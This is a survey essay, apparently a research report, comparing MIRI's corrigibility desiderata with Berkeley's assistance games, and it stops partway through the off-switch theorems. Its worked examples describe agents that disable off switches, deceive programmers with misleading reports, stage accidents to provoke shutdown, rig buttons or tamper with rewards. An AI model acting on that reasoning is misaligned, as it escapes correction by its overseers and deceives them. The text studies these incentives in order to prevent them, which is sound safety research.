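# Two formal traditions in corrigibility research compared: stated desiderata and assistance games

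## What corrigibility means and who set out to formalise it

Corrigibility is an artificial agent's disposition to tolerate or assist correction, including shutdown, by the people responsible for it. When programmers find a bug in ordinary software, they can stop the program and rewrite it. Corrigibility research concerns systems capable enough to interfere with that process, for example by hiding the fault or disabling the off switch.

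Two groups of researchers have tried to state the problem mathematically. Researchers in the desiderata tradition, which began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), list what a corrigible agent must do and test candidate designs against the list. Those in the assistance-game tradition, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, model a human and a robot as partners in a game in which only the human knows the goal, and derive the conditions under which the robot does best by leaving a decision to the human.

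*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest early definition. Under this definition, a corrigible agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it tends to repair the damage or at least report it. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it rewrites itself, and ensures that any new agents it builds are corrigible too. An agent could meet all four conditions while pursuing a badly mistaken goal, and its programmers would still be able to correct the mistake.

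Some authors use the word more narrowly. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes corrigible agents as agents that let a human switch them off, which covers only part of the first condition.

### The decision theory that both groups use

Both traditions describe agents in terms from economics and game theory. A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. For example, the utility function of a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella to work might assign 10 to arriving dry with her hands free, 8 to arriving dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to arriving soaked.

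*Expected utility* is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If the chance of rain is 10 percent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Taking it gives 8 whether or not it rains, so leaving it is the better choice for her.

The 10 percent is her *prior*, the probability she holds before new evidence arrives. Now she sees dark clouds. Suppose such clouds appear on 90 percent of rainy mornings and 20 percent of dry ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the chance of rain is now (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2), or one third. Leaving the umbrella is now worth only about 6.7, so she should take it. Her choice changed because the evidence changed her beliefs, while her utility function stayed the same.

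In a *game with private information*, each player's result depends on what the others do, and at least one player knows something the others do not. A host cooking for a new guest is in such a game. Both want the guest to enjoy the meal, but only the guest knows her tastes, so the host has to judge them from what she says and what she leaves on her plate. She has a reason to make her signals clear, since they help the host cook her a better dinner next time.

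When researchers write that an agent "prefers" one action to another, they usually mean only that the action has the higher expected utility, not that the agent has feelings. They model advanced AI this way because of an argument about consistency, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented at an early conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained that someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off by her own standards. He cited a theorem of economics which holds that an agent avoids such losses only if it acts as though it maximises some expected utility, and he expected self-improving systems to remove their own inconsistencies until they came close to that ideal.

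It is unclear how far real systems will follow this path, and some people who use the model have doubts themselves. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author of the main Berkeley papers, told Filan (2021) in an interview for a podcast on AI risk that the field seemed to be moving away from systems that look like ideal Bayesian agents. He also thought it was probably a mistake to build systems whose behaviour tends towards full rationality in this sense. The model is still useful for working out which incentives a capable planner would have if nobody designed the system to remove them.

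### Why a fixed goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown

Suppose a robot maximises expected utility, and its utility is 1 if it delivers a cup of coffee and 0 if it does not. There is a 5 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and nothing else can go wrong. If the robot leaves its off switch alone, its expected utility is 0.95. If it can first disable the switch without lowering the coffee's value, its expected utility is 1, so it disables the switch. It would still do so if the tampering delayed the coffee and lowered its value to 0.98. It would do better to leave the switch alone only if the value fell below 0.95.

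The utility function in this example contains no term for survival. Staying switched on is an *instrumental* goal, meaning that it is useful for achieving almost any other goal. The robot would still have this goal even if it could predict that the human will have a good reason for pressing the switch, because its utility function doesn't include the human's reasons either.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper for the same conference, set out the general argument. Omohundro's talk applied it to a chess-playing robot. Once turned off, the robot plays no more games, so any action that allows this scores very low by its own measure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, brought the argument to general readers in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in June 2016. The robot in that article has the sole task of fetching coffee, which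 gives it a strong incentive to disable its off switch or even to remove anyone who might get in its way. Later authors repeat the short version from a workshop slide by Russell (2017), "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors cite the opposing view that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs self-preservation into it. The coffee example answers that objection for a maximiser that can foresee being switched off and act to prevent it, but not for a simple program that doesn't plan this way. Soares and colleagues likewise say that it is straightforward to make a weak agent stop at the press of a button. The difficulty appears only when the agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating the people around it or building a successor without a button. Omohundro's claim was also limited,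 because by a "drive" he meant a tendency that is present unless designers explicitly counteract it, which leaves open whether they can.

The same reasoning applies to milder corrections than shutdown. Suppose the programmers gave an agent the utility function U, discover that they meant U*, and want to replace U with U*. The replacement is a bad outcome by the standard of U, because a future agent that maximises U* will produce less of what U rewards. By default, then, the agent has an incentive to prevent the change, and perhaps to deceive the programmers about what it is maximising. Soares and colleagues point out that this holds even if the agent fully understands that its programmers intended U*, because that knowledge gives it no reason to act on their intention.

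### MIRI and Stuart Armstrong

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the first formal proposal for removing the incentive. The paper begins with a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned against humanity. The threat alone achieves little, because a capable AI can plan to seize the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong suggested giving the AI a utility function that counts an explosion as exactly as good as the alternative. The AI then gains nothing by interfering with the detonator, and a plan that ignores the detonator is simpler and less likely to fail.

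*Utility indifference* is a correction to the utility function that compensates the agent for being shut down, so that it expects the same utility either way. The approach is attractive because designers need access to the utility function but no deep understanding of it, since they only have to equalise two expected values. Armstrong, who proposed the idea, warned that a self-improving AI might change its utility function in ways that defeated the correction's purpose.

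MIRI, a nonprofit, took up the problem a few years later. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky soon concluded that giving such a system the right values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned to that instead. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the next five years mainly on foundational mathematics. It has since lost confidence that technical work will succeed in time and now campaigns for a halt to AI development.

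MIRI is also based in the city of Berkeley, and already described itself that way in its 2016 fundraising appeal. In this report, "the Berkeley approach" refers only to the work of the university group.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues were discussing correctable AI before they had a settled name for it. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested "corrigible" in 2014. In October of that year, MIRI announced the paper "Corrigibility", by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Armstrong. The four presented it at a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas, in January 2015.

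The paper narrows its broad definition to one test case, the *shutdown problem*: how to design a capable agent that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes the order. Soares and his coauthors did not expect anybody to fit real machines with such a shutdown button. They chose shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction and therefore the easiest to formalise. They set five conditions for a satisfactory utility function, examined several candidates, including Armstrong's indifference method, and reported that none met all five.

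### Russell's group at UC Berkeley

Russell came to the subject from mainstream computer science. He co-wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, and by 2014 he was arguing in public debates that advanced AI could be dangerous. His *Scientific American* article proposed three principles for safer machines. A machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, it should start out uncertain what those values are, and it should learn about them by observing human choices. On this view, the problem with the coffee robot is that it is certain of its goal.

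Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) published the formal version in June 2016, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Hadfield-Menell was then a doctoral student, and his co-authors Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell were his advisers. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers the *reward function* behind observed behaviour. A reward function scores each step, and the agent tries to maximise the total score. A robot that simply adopts the reward function it infers from watching people in the morning will try to get coffee for itself. The paper also points out that the older method assumes people act as if nobody were watching, but making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody else to do it. A good teacher explains the steps and shows where the spare coffee is.

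Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) therefore makes the human a player. The game begins with a random draw of a state of the world and a parameter, θ, that fixes what the human values. Only the human observes θ, but both players know the prior from which it was drawn. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose their actions and observe each other's choice, and both receive the same reward, which θ determines. This gives the robot, like the host in the dinner game, a reason to learn what the human values, and gives the human a reason to teach it, so nobody needs to program either aim separately.

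The broader class of such models is called *assistance games*, a term Russell was using in his lectures by 2020. Hadfield-Menell regards CIRL as the simplest base case of these games. It has one human with fixed values, whereas the real situation involves many people whose values change.

The Open Philanthropy Project granted UC Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to help launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under Russell's leadership, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). CHAI describes its aim in *About* as turning AI research towards "provably beneficial systems".

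The group then applied its model to shutdown. In the *off-switch game* of 2016, the robot makes a single decision, whether to act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human's verdict. Researchers in this field call the choice to wait *deference*, and the paper's main theorem gives conditions under which an uncertain robot will defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the work in 2017 in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

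The off-switch paper grew directly out of MIRI's "Corrigibility". Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the group had wanted to translate some of that paper's ideas into an assistance game. The off-switch paper also drew on Russell's experience of debates in which fellow researchers failed to see the incentive to avoid shutdown. But the translation changed the problem. In MIRI's model, the button is pressed with a certain probability, and the press gives the agent no information about what it should value. In the Berkeley model, the human presses the switch because she knows something the robot does not, so the press, unlike a power cut caused by lightning, is evidence about the goal.

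Soares and colleagues had already considered agents that are uncertain about the utility function, and thought this approach unlikely to lead to a general understanding of corrigibility. They argued that if the programmers made a mistake in the instructions for working out the right goal, such an agent would still resist their attempts to correct those instructions. The Berkeley programme began from uncertainty about the utility function, which the other tradition's founding paper had set aside, and much of the disagreement between the two traditions goes back to this difference.

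The evidence begins with MIRI's proofs of failure, followed by the Berkeley theorems on deference, the counterexamples to them, and the largely informal argument about a robot that has learned all it can. Next come constructive proofs and experiments, then a comparison of what each group counts as progress, and finally what the two groups have written about each other's work.

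## Proofs that candidate utility functions fail the shutdown desiderata

Soares and colleagues study an agent that acts only twice, with one observation in between. This model lets the agent interfere with its shutdown button, and is small enough that each proof takes only a few lines.

### The three-step model and the five desiderata

The agent first takes an action, a1, from a finite list. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or don't. The agent makes an observation, o, from which it learns whether they pressed the button and perhaps other things, and then takes a second action, a2. It assigns a probability to each observation given each first action, so it can predict that some first actions make a press more likely than others.

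A utility function U gives a number to each combination of a first action a1, an observation o and a second action a2. The agent plans backwards by working out which a2 would score highest for each a1 and o. It then takes the a1 with the highest expected score, given those later choices.

U is built from two utility functions, U_N for normal work and U_S for shutting down. The programmers write U_N as a first attempt at stating their own goals. Soares and colleagues treat it as untrusted, because nobody would need the shutdown button if U_N were certain to be right. They assume that the programmers already have a suitable U_S, but admit that this is unrealistic. It is unclear, for example, how an agent should shut down if the order comes while it is putting up a building. If it lets go of all its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it must first take down what it has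 built, parts of it have to keep running for hours or days.

The task is to combine U_N and U_S into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if these obey shutdown commands too.
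5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

Without the last item, a machine that never did anything would satisfy the list. The list is also narrower than the paper's opening definition of corrigibility. It says nothing about repairing a broken button, and it covers deception only where it would affect whether the button is pressed.

### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

The simplest combination uses U_N if there is no press and U_S if there is one. Let U_S equal a constant c if the agent shuts down after a press, and some lower number if it carries on. The agent then obeys every press, which satisfies desideratum 1, but the size of c causes a problem.

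Adding 50 to all of a utility function's values, or doubling them, doesn't change the preferences it expresses, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. Once the programmers have joined two functions together, making such a change to only one of them can change the combined preferences, because these depend on how c compares with the values of U_N.

In this example, a warehouse robot's honest work is worth 100 under U_N if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50 percent. The robot could instead spend some of its time influencing the programmers, which lowers the value of its work to 90. Writing a misleading report that reassures them lowers the chance of a press to 10 percent, while staging an alarming accident raises it to 90 percent. The table gives the expected utility of each action for three values of c.

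| Reward for shutdown (c) | Work honestly | Write the misleading report | Stage the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 86 | 54 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 150 | 125 | 96 | 144 |

When c is 50, the robot deceives the programmers to avoid a press of the shutdown button, and when c is 150, it frightens them into pressing it. Theorems 1 and 2 of the 2015 paper generalise this. If any action is worse under U_N than some default action but makes a press less likely, the agent prefers it to the default whenever c is below some threshold. If the worse action makes a press more likely, the agent prefers it whenever c is above some threshold.

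Comparing the two expected utilities gives a lower threshold of v − q × k / d, where v is the value of the manipulative action if the button is not pressed, q is the default chance that it is not pressed, k is the utility lost by manipulating, and d is the amount by which the manipulation raises that chance. For the misleading report, the lower threshold is 90 − 0.5 × 10 / 0.4, or 77.5. The same comparison for the staged accident gives an upper threshold of 102.5.

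Soares and colleagues consider it potentially very dangerous to set the reward for shutdown too high, because the agent would then want the button pressed. The programmers intend to press the button when the agent behaves badly, so an agent that cannot reach the button has a reason to behave badly on purpose.

The robot works honestly when the constant is between 77.5 and 102.5, so a sensible constant is enough in this small example. But the safe range depends on how much utility the robot loses by manipulating. If it loses 1 instead of 10 for each of the report and the accident, the range shrinks to between 97.75 and 100.25. As the loss approaches zero, the range narrows to 100, the utility the robot can achieve if nobody presses.

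A constant that is right on the first day can also become wrong later. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. It now has more to lose, so it gains an incentive to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. An agent whose prospects get worse gains an incentive to cause a press. If a new order raises the value of the robot's honest work to 200 while c stays at 100, honest work has an expected utility of 150, and the misleading report has 181 after a deduction of 10.

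### How utility indifference balances the two cases

The reward for shutdown therefore has to move with the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues adapted the indifference method that Armstrong had proposed in 2010, and defined U as follows:

- If there is no press, U = U_N.
- If there is a press, U = U_S + f(a1).

The correction term f(a1) depends on the agent's first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

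E[U_N | no press; a1] is the expected value of U_N, given that the agent took action a1 and no press followed. Adding it compensates the agent for what it would have achieved had it kept running, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. Subtracting E[U_S | press; a1] removes what the agent expects to gain from U_S, so it has no reason to cause a press either.

The correction f(a1) is the same whichever second action a2 the agent takes. After a press, it adds the same number to the score of every available a2, so the agent picks the a2 that maximises U_S (Theorem 3), which means it shuts down when told to. The definition is therefore not circular, even though f(a1) depends on what the agent will do after a press, and that choice depends on U, which contains f(a1).

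Its behaviour before the observation follows from a short calculation. If there is no press, the expected value of U is E[U_N | no press; a1] by definition. If there is a press, the expected value is

E[U_S | press; a1] + E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

The terms in U_S cancel, which again leaves E[U_N | no press; a1]. Both cases have the same value, so the agent ranks its first actions by E[U_N | no press; a1] alone, whatever the chance of a press (Theorem 4).

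Honest work now has an expected utility of 100 for the warehouse robot, with or without a press, while the misleading report and the staged accident each have 90. The robot works honestly however little utility it would lose by manipulating, and it still does after the new order arrives, because the correction rises with the value of the work.

Theorem 5 restates the result in terms of belief. The agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. The agent's actual beliefs are accurate, and it may well predict a press, but this prediction doesn't affect its choice. Both failures of the design come from this property.

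### Why the agent will not pay to keep its machinery shutdownable

Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and has to write the software for its cranes and diggers. It can make the machines stop safely when the programmers press the button, or leave this feature out and save a little time.

Suppose the project is worth 100 under U_N without the feature and 99.9 with it. After a press, U_S is 0 if everything stops and −1,000,000 if the agent stops but the machines go on running. The correction term f cancels this penalty. If the agent leaves the feature out, f is 100 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,100, so the agent's total utility after a press is −1,000,000 + 1,000,100 = 100. If it includes the feature, f and the total are both 99.9. The agent therefore leaves the feature out.

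Theorem 6 gives the general result. If one action is even slightly better than another under U_N when there is no press, the agent takes it, no matter how much worse it is under U_S when there is a press. This follows directly from Theorem 4, which shows that the agent ranks its first actions by E[U_N | no press; a1], an expression that does not include U_S.

The same reasoning applies when the agent acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own source code. It would build shutdownable machines if they were easier to build, but it would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make them shutdownable, so the design fails desideratum 4. Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids this failure, though an agent built that way still acts as if it held false beliefs and may accept bad gambles.

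### Why the agent gains by rigging the button to bad news

Soares and colleagues show a different failure with a coin toss. The agent observes both whether the programmers have pressed the button and how the coin has landed. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails 0. The agent can either watch or build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, heads and tails are equally likely given no press, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Heads is then certain given no press, and the expected utility is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, and because the gain is 5, it would do so even if building the arm reduced its utility by 4. An ordinary U_N-maximiser would gain nothing from the arm, because the arm doesn't affect the coin and the unconditional expected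 value of U_N is 5 either way.

This is consistent with Theorem 4, which only rules out accepting a loss to change the chance of a press when doing so has no other benefit. The arm also changes which outcomes remain possible when there is no press. The agent ranks its actions by the average over those outcomes, so it can raise the average by arranging a press in all the bad ones.

The arm breaks desideratum 3. In the reverse case, somebody has already installed an arm that presses the button on heads, and the agent gains by removing it, which breaks desideratum 2.

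This is harmless with a coin, but Soares and colleagues describe versions that would be harmful. An agent might gamble on a very unlikely outcome and arrange its own shutdown if that outcome doesn't occur. If it cannot reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go worse than hoped, so that the programmers press the button. If it realises that the programmers would shut it down after news that is very good under U_N, it has an incentive to change the programmers.

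Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour with evidential decision theory, the view that an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The philosopher David Lewis criticised it in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". The comparison suggests a possible repair, which is to have the agent reason about what its action would cause instead of what it would indicate. Later researchers developed this idea into designs covered under the constructive proofs. Soares and colleagues expected the problem with the construction machinery to be harder to fix, because it comes from the compensation itself.

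### When indifference is enough

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, examined utility indifference again in a more detailed model, which includes the human's own utility and separates the agent's decision to obey from the question of whether everything it has built actually stops. They found four conditions under which indifference works:

- Whenever the agent acts as if no shutdown order will come, the human must still be *vigilant*, meaning that she orders a shutdown whenever she would expect to be worse off letting the agent continue.
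- The agent's first action must leave it able to obey.
- An order to shut down and an order to carry on must both have some chance of occurring, whatever the agent does.
- A shutdown must never have negative expected utility for the human.

If all four conditions hold and the penalty for ignoring an order is large enough, the agent obeys every shutdown order that can arise. But the conditions on vigilance and the ability to obey assume much of what desiderata 2 and 4 were meant to secure, and the correction term provides neither vigilance nor that ability.

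Carey and Everitt also constructed a case in which the human stops being vigilant. She prefers a shutdown half the time, and if the agent leaves her alone, she orders one exactly when she prefers it. If the agent manipulates her, she may fail to give the order. Manipulation also raises the ordinary reward the agent expects when no order comes, so the indifferent agent manipulates her. It then obeys every order it receives, yet her expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than a shutdown. Utility indifference removes the agent's incentive to influence the order for its own sake, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid influencing the order as a side effect.

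### How far the 2015 proofs reach

An agent that meets desideratum 5 to the letter must fail desideratum 4. A U_N-maximiser would leave the halt feature out of its cranes to save 0.1, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until the button is pressed must leave it out too. An agent that includes the feature departs from U_N, and the programmers then have to decide how far it may depart. Requiring it to preserve its ability to shut down "at all costs" is a poor answer, because it could use enormous resources checking and rechecking that it can still shut down. Soares and colleagues left open how much time and effort the agent should devote to this, and questioned whether they had formulated the two desiderata correctly.

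The theorems in "Corrigibility" cover two kinds of design, a fixed reward for shutdown and one particular correction term. They do not prove that every combination of U_N and U_S must fail. The paper suggests only that "it seems possible" that no simple combination of this form will work, and that a solution may require giving up utility maximisation, for which it offers no replacement.

They rejected two other designs by argument alone. One makes the agent uncertain about its utility function, and a section below covers the dispute about it. The other adds penalties to the utility function for deceiving people, blocking the button or building machines without one. An agent with the wrong goal still gains by hiding this from its programmers, so a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways to influence their beliefs that the penalty doesn't cover. Even if the search is likely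 to fail, the programmers have built a machine that looks for ways to harm them. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted an agent that never has an incentive to do these things.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a broader impossibility result. In Nayebi's model, no agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward can meet all five desiderata across a class of environments with three features. The agent can switch itself off, after which its reward is zero for ever. It can tamper with its reward, which fixes all later rewards at a constant more than twice as high as any genuine one. Some states are catastrophic for humans but carry a positive reward. An agent with any positive reward ahead of it will therefore refuse to switch off, and it will gain more from tampering than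 from anything else it could do.

This does not settle what Soares and colleagues suspected. Because the reward after shutdown is fixed at zero, Nayebi's agent is in the same position as the warehouse robot when c is too low, and the assumption excludes the compensation that indifference depends on. The tampering argument also applies only to an agent that values the altered rewards. The agent in the 2015 model judges the future by its current utility function, so inflating a reward signal would not in itself benefit it.

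### Thornley's theorems about preferences

All the results so far concern agents that maximise a utility function. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, asks which features of an agent's preferences lead it to interfere with the shutdown button, whether or not a utility function can represent those preferences. Thornley wanted a list of such conditions to guide the search for a solution, since a safe agent has to violate at least one condition in any set that guarantees interference.

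His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50 percent if it leaves the button alone, 10 percent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 percent if it tries to cause one. The agent shuts down at once if the button is pressed and carries on otherwise. Its choice affects only the chance of a press, not what happens after a press or after no press. The agent has preferences over *lotteries*, which are sets of possible futures with a probability for each.

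The First Theorem assumes that the agent meets six conditions:

- *Option Set Independence*: how it ranks two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- *Transitivity*: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- *Better Chances*: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.
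- *Backward Induction*: it predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: if two futures differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button, it is indifferent between them.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: moving probability between things it is indifferent about makes no difference to it.

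Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what would happen after one.

In the proof, the future after a press is the same whichever option the agent took, except for the attempt at interference, to which the agent is indifferent. The same is true of the future after no press. All three options are therefore gambles over the same two outcomes, with a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of a press. By Better Chances, an agent that prefers to carry on wants the lowest chance of a press, and one that prefers to shut down wants the highest.

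The theorem does not apply to an agent that has no preference between the two futures. Thornley's Second Theorem shows that such cases are rare for an agent that satisfies *Completeness* as well as Option Set Independence and Transitivity. For any two lotteries, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its life may be short or long, and it may discover between zero and five facts. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two. It prefers a long life with three facts to a long life with two, so by transitivity it must prefer the long life with three to the short life with three. The agent can therefore be indifferent between any given short life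 and at most one long life. There are 36 pairs of a short life and a long one, and it can be indifferent about at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short life or the long one, so it may have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

The First Theorem assumes that interference uses none of the agent's resources. In practice, it would take time and energy that the agent could use for its work. The Third Theorem shows that this is not enough to deter patient agents. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and places no value on an extra day in which it discovers nothing. Then it would also rather discover no facts today and 101 tomorrow than discover 50 today and shut down before it can discover more, so it would give up today's 50 facts to delay the shutdown. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up, but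 an agent with no patience could not carry out a plan.

Thornley examined the conditions and found none that a useful agent could clearly be trained to violate in a way that would also make it safe. Armstrong's indifference method violates Option Set Independence. The warehouse robot values shutdown the same as whatever it could otherwise achieve, so when an order worth 200 becomes available, it goes from being indifferent between shutdown and a day's work worth 100 to preferring shutdown. Thornley thought the approach promising, but pointed to the failures that Soares and colleagues had already found. Thornley's own proposal, also covered under the constructive proofs, gives up Completeness.

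The most obvious condition to challenge is indifference to attempted manipulation, since developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with its button. Thornley doubts that they could rely on the result. They might train it against every method of interference they can think of, such as blocking a person's way to the button or making threats. The agent might then learn a general aversion to interference or a separate aversion to each of those methods, and Thornley argues that nobody understands these systems well enough to tell which. Even a general aversion might be too weak to hold when the agent sees an unusually large opportunity. This resembles the 2015 argument against penalties, but the weak point is now what the agent learned in training rather than a definition the programmers wrote.

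### Thorstad's objection

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that the First Theorem follows from its assumptions but denies that we can learn much from it about agents that have been asked to shut down. He wants to know whether the theorem supports fears of an existential catastrophe, so he considers only cases in which the agent's actions would lead to one, and asks whether the agent would resist a request to stop.

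He compares the agent to his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating the thing to leaving it, but once its owner has told it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it. In Thornley's model, nobody makes a request before the agent chooses whether to interfere, so the theorem describes only what the agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything.

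Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a human may ask the agent to shut down, and argues that this changes two things, the first being what the agent believes. A request is evidence that something will go badly wrong if the agent carries on, and if the possible harm is catastrophic, even a modest rise in its probability may be enough to make the agent prefer shutdown. The theorem still applies, but it now implies that the agent will try to get the shutdown button pressed, which is also a failure by Thornley's definition of the problem. Thorstad dropped the rule against causing a shutdown from his own definition because he sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging one when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

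Once somebody has asked for a shutdown, an agent that prevents the button press is also defying that person. An agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between defying a request and complying with it, so it violates the condition on attempted manipulation without any special training about buttons. Thorstad thinks Thornley's doubts about such training matter only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop.

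Both changes depend on the agent's goals. A warning that people will be harmed affects what an agent does only if its utility function gives weight to that harm. Soares and colleagues wanted the button to work even if U_N is badly wrong, including when it ignores what people want.

Thorstad anticipates this reply. Defenders of the theorem could assume that advanced agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, but he thinks they would have to argue for that assumption. Thornley argues only that it will be hard to build agents that always do what we want. Thorstad writes that his dog does not always do what he wants either, "but he will not eat me," and he thinks Thornley's claim falls far short of showing that an agent would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

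He is right that the theorem cannot show how likely shutdown resistance is, since it takes the agent's preferences as given. But his objection does not show that resistance is unlikely, because that also depends on the agent's preferences. The Berkeley group assumed that the robot shares the human's reward, which let them calculate when the robot does best by complying.

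## Theorems on when an uncertain robot lets a human switch it off

The Berkeley theorems on shutdown concern the off-switch game, a very small assistance game. This section describes the general model of assistance games first, because it explains why the robot treats the human's choices as evidence.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an assistance game by listing its parts:

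- S, the set of possible states of the world.
- A^H and A^R, the actions available to the human and to the robot.
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ, the set of possible values of θ, the parameter that fixes what the human values.
- R, the reward function, which gives a number for each combination of state, human action, robot action and θ.
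- P0, the probability distribution from which chance draws the first state and θ.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

In words, two partners work for the same score, and only one of them knows the scoring rule.

A *policy* is a rule that tells a player what to do after any sequence of events. The players must find the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. Problems in which two players hold different information are usually extremely hard to compute, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this one reduces to a planning problem for a single agent. They imagine a coordinator who does not know θ and gives the human an instruction for each value θ might have. The robot can therefore play optimally by tracking only the current state and its own probabilities for θ. This result describes the best the two could do if they agreed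 on their policies before the human learned θ. Real people and robots would often have no such agreement.

An example from the same paper shows how the human's actions become signals. She makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to her and a staple 1 − θ dollars. At first, the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

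Suppose θ is 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.02, rather than one of each, worth $1.00. But the robot would take two staples as a sign that she wants staples and make 90 of them, worth $45.90. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth $50. She therefore gives up two cents to inform the robot. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gives the full solution, in which she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 0.446 and 0.554.

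### Three moves and two replies

In the off-switch game, the robot has one plan, and V is the plan's value to the human compared with switching the robot off. The human knows V, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first, and the human's decision matters only if the robot waits for it. The table shows the payoff that both players receive.

| Robot's move | Human presses the off switch | Human lets the robot go ahead |
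|---|---|---|
| Wait for her verdict | 0 | V |
| Act at once | V | V |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

"Act at once" covers every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she cannot simply write down her utility function for the robot, so the robot is still somewhat uncertain about V when the game begins. They also assume that waiting does no harm and doesn't reduce the plan's value.

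Let π(V) be the probability that she lets the robot go ahead when the plan is worth V. Waiting then has an expected value of E[π(V) × V], acting has E[V], and switching off has 0. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(V) × V] − max{E[V], 0}

If the better alternative is to act, Δ equals E[−V × (1 − π(V))], which is the harm she prevents by pressing the switch minus the benefit she blocks. If the better alternative is to switch off, Δ equals E[π(V) × V], the net value of the actions she allows. In both cases, Δ is the smaller of these two quantities.

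### Why the robot waits for a rational human

A rational human lets the robot go ahead exactly when V is zero or more. With such a human, waiting is never worse for the robot than either alternative (Theorem 1). Waiting is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to V being positive and some to V being negative.

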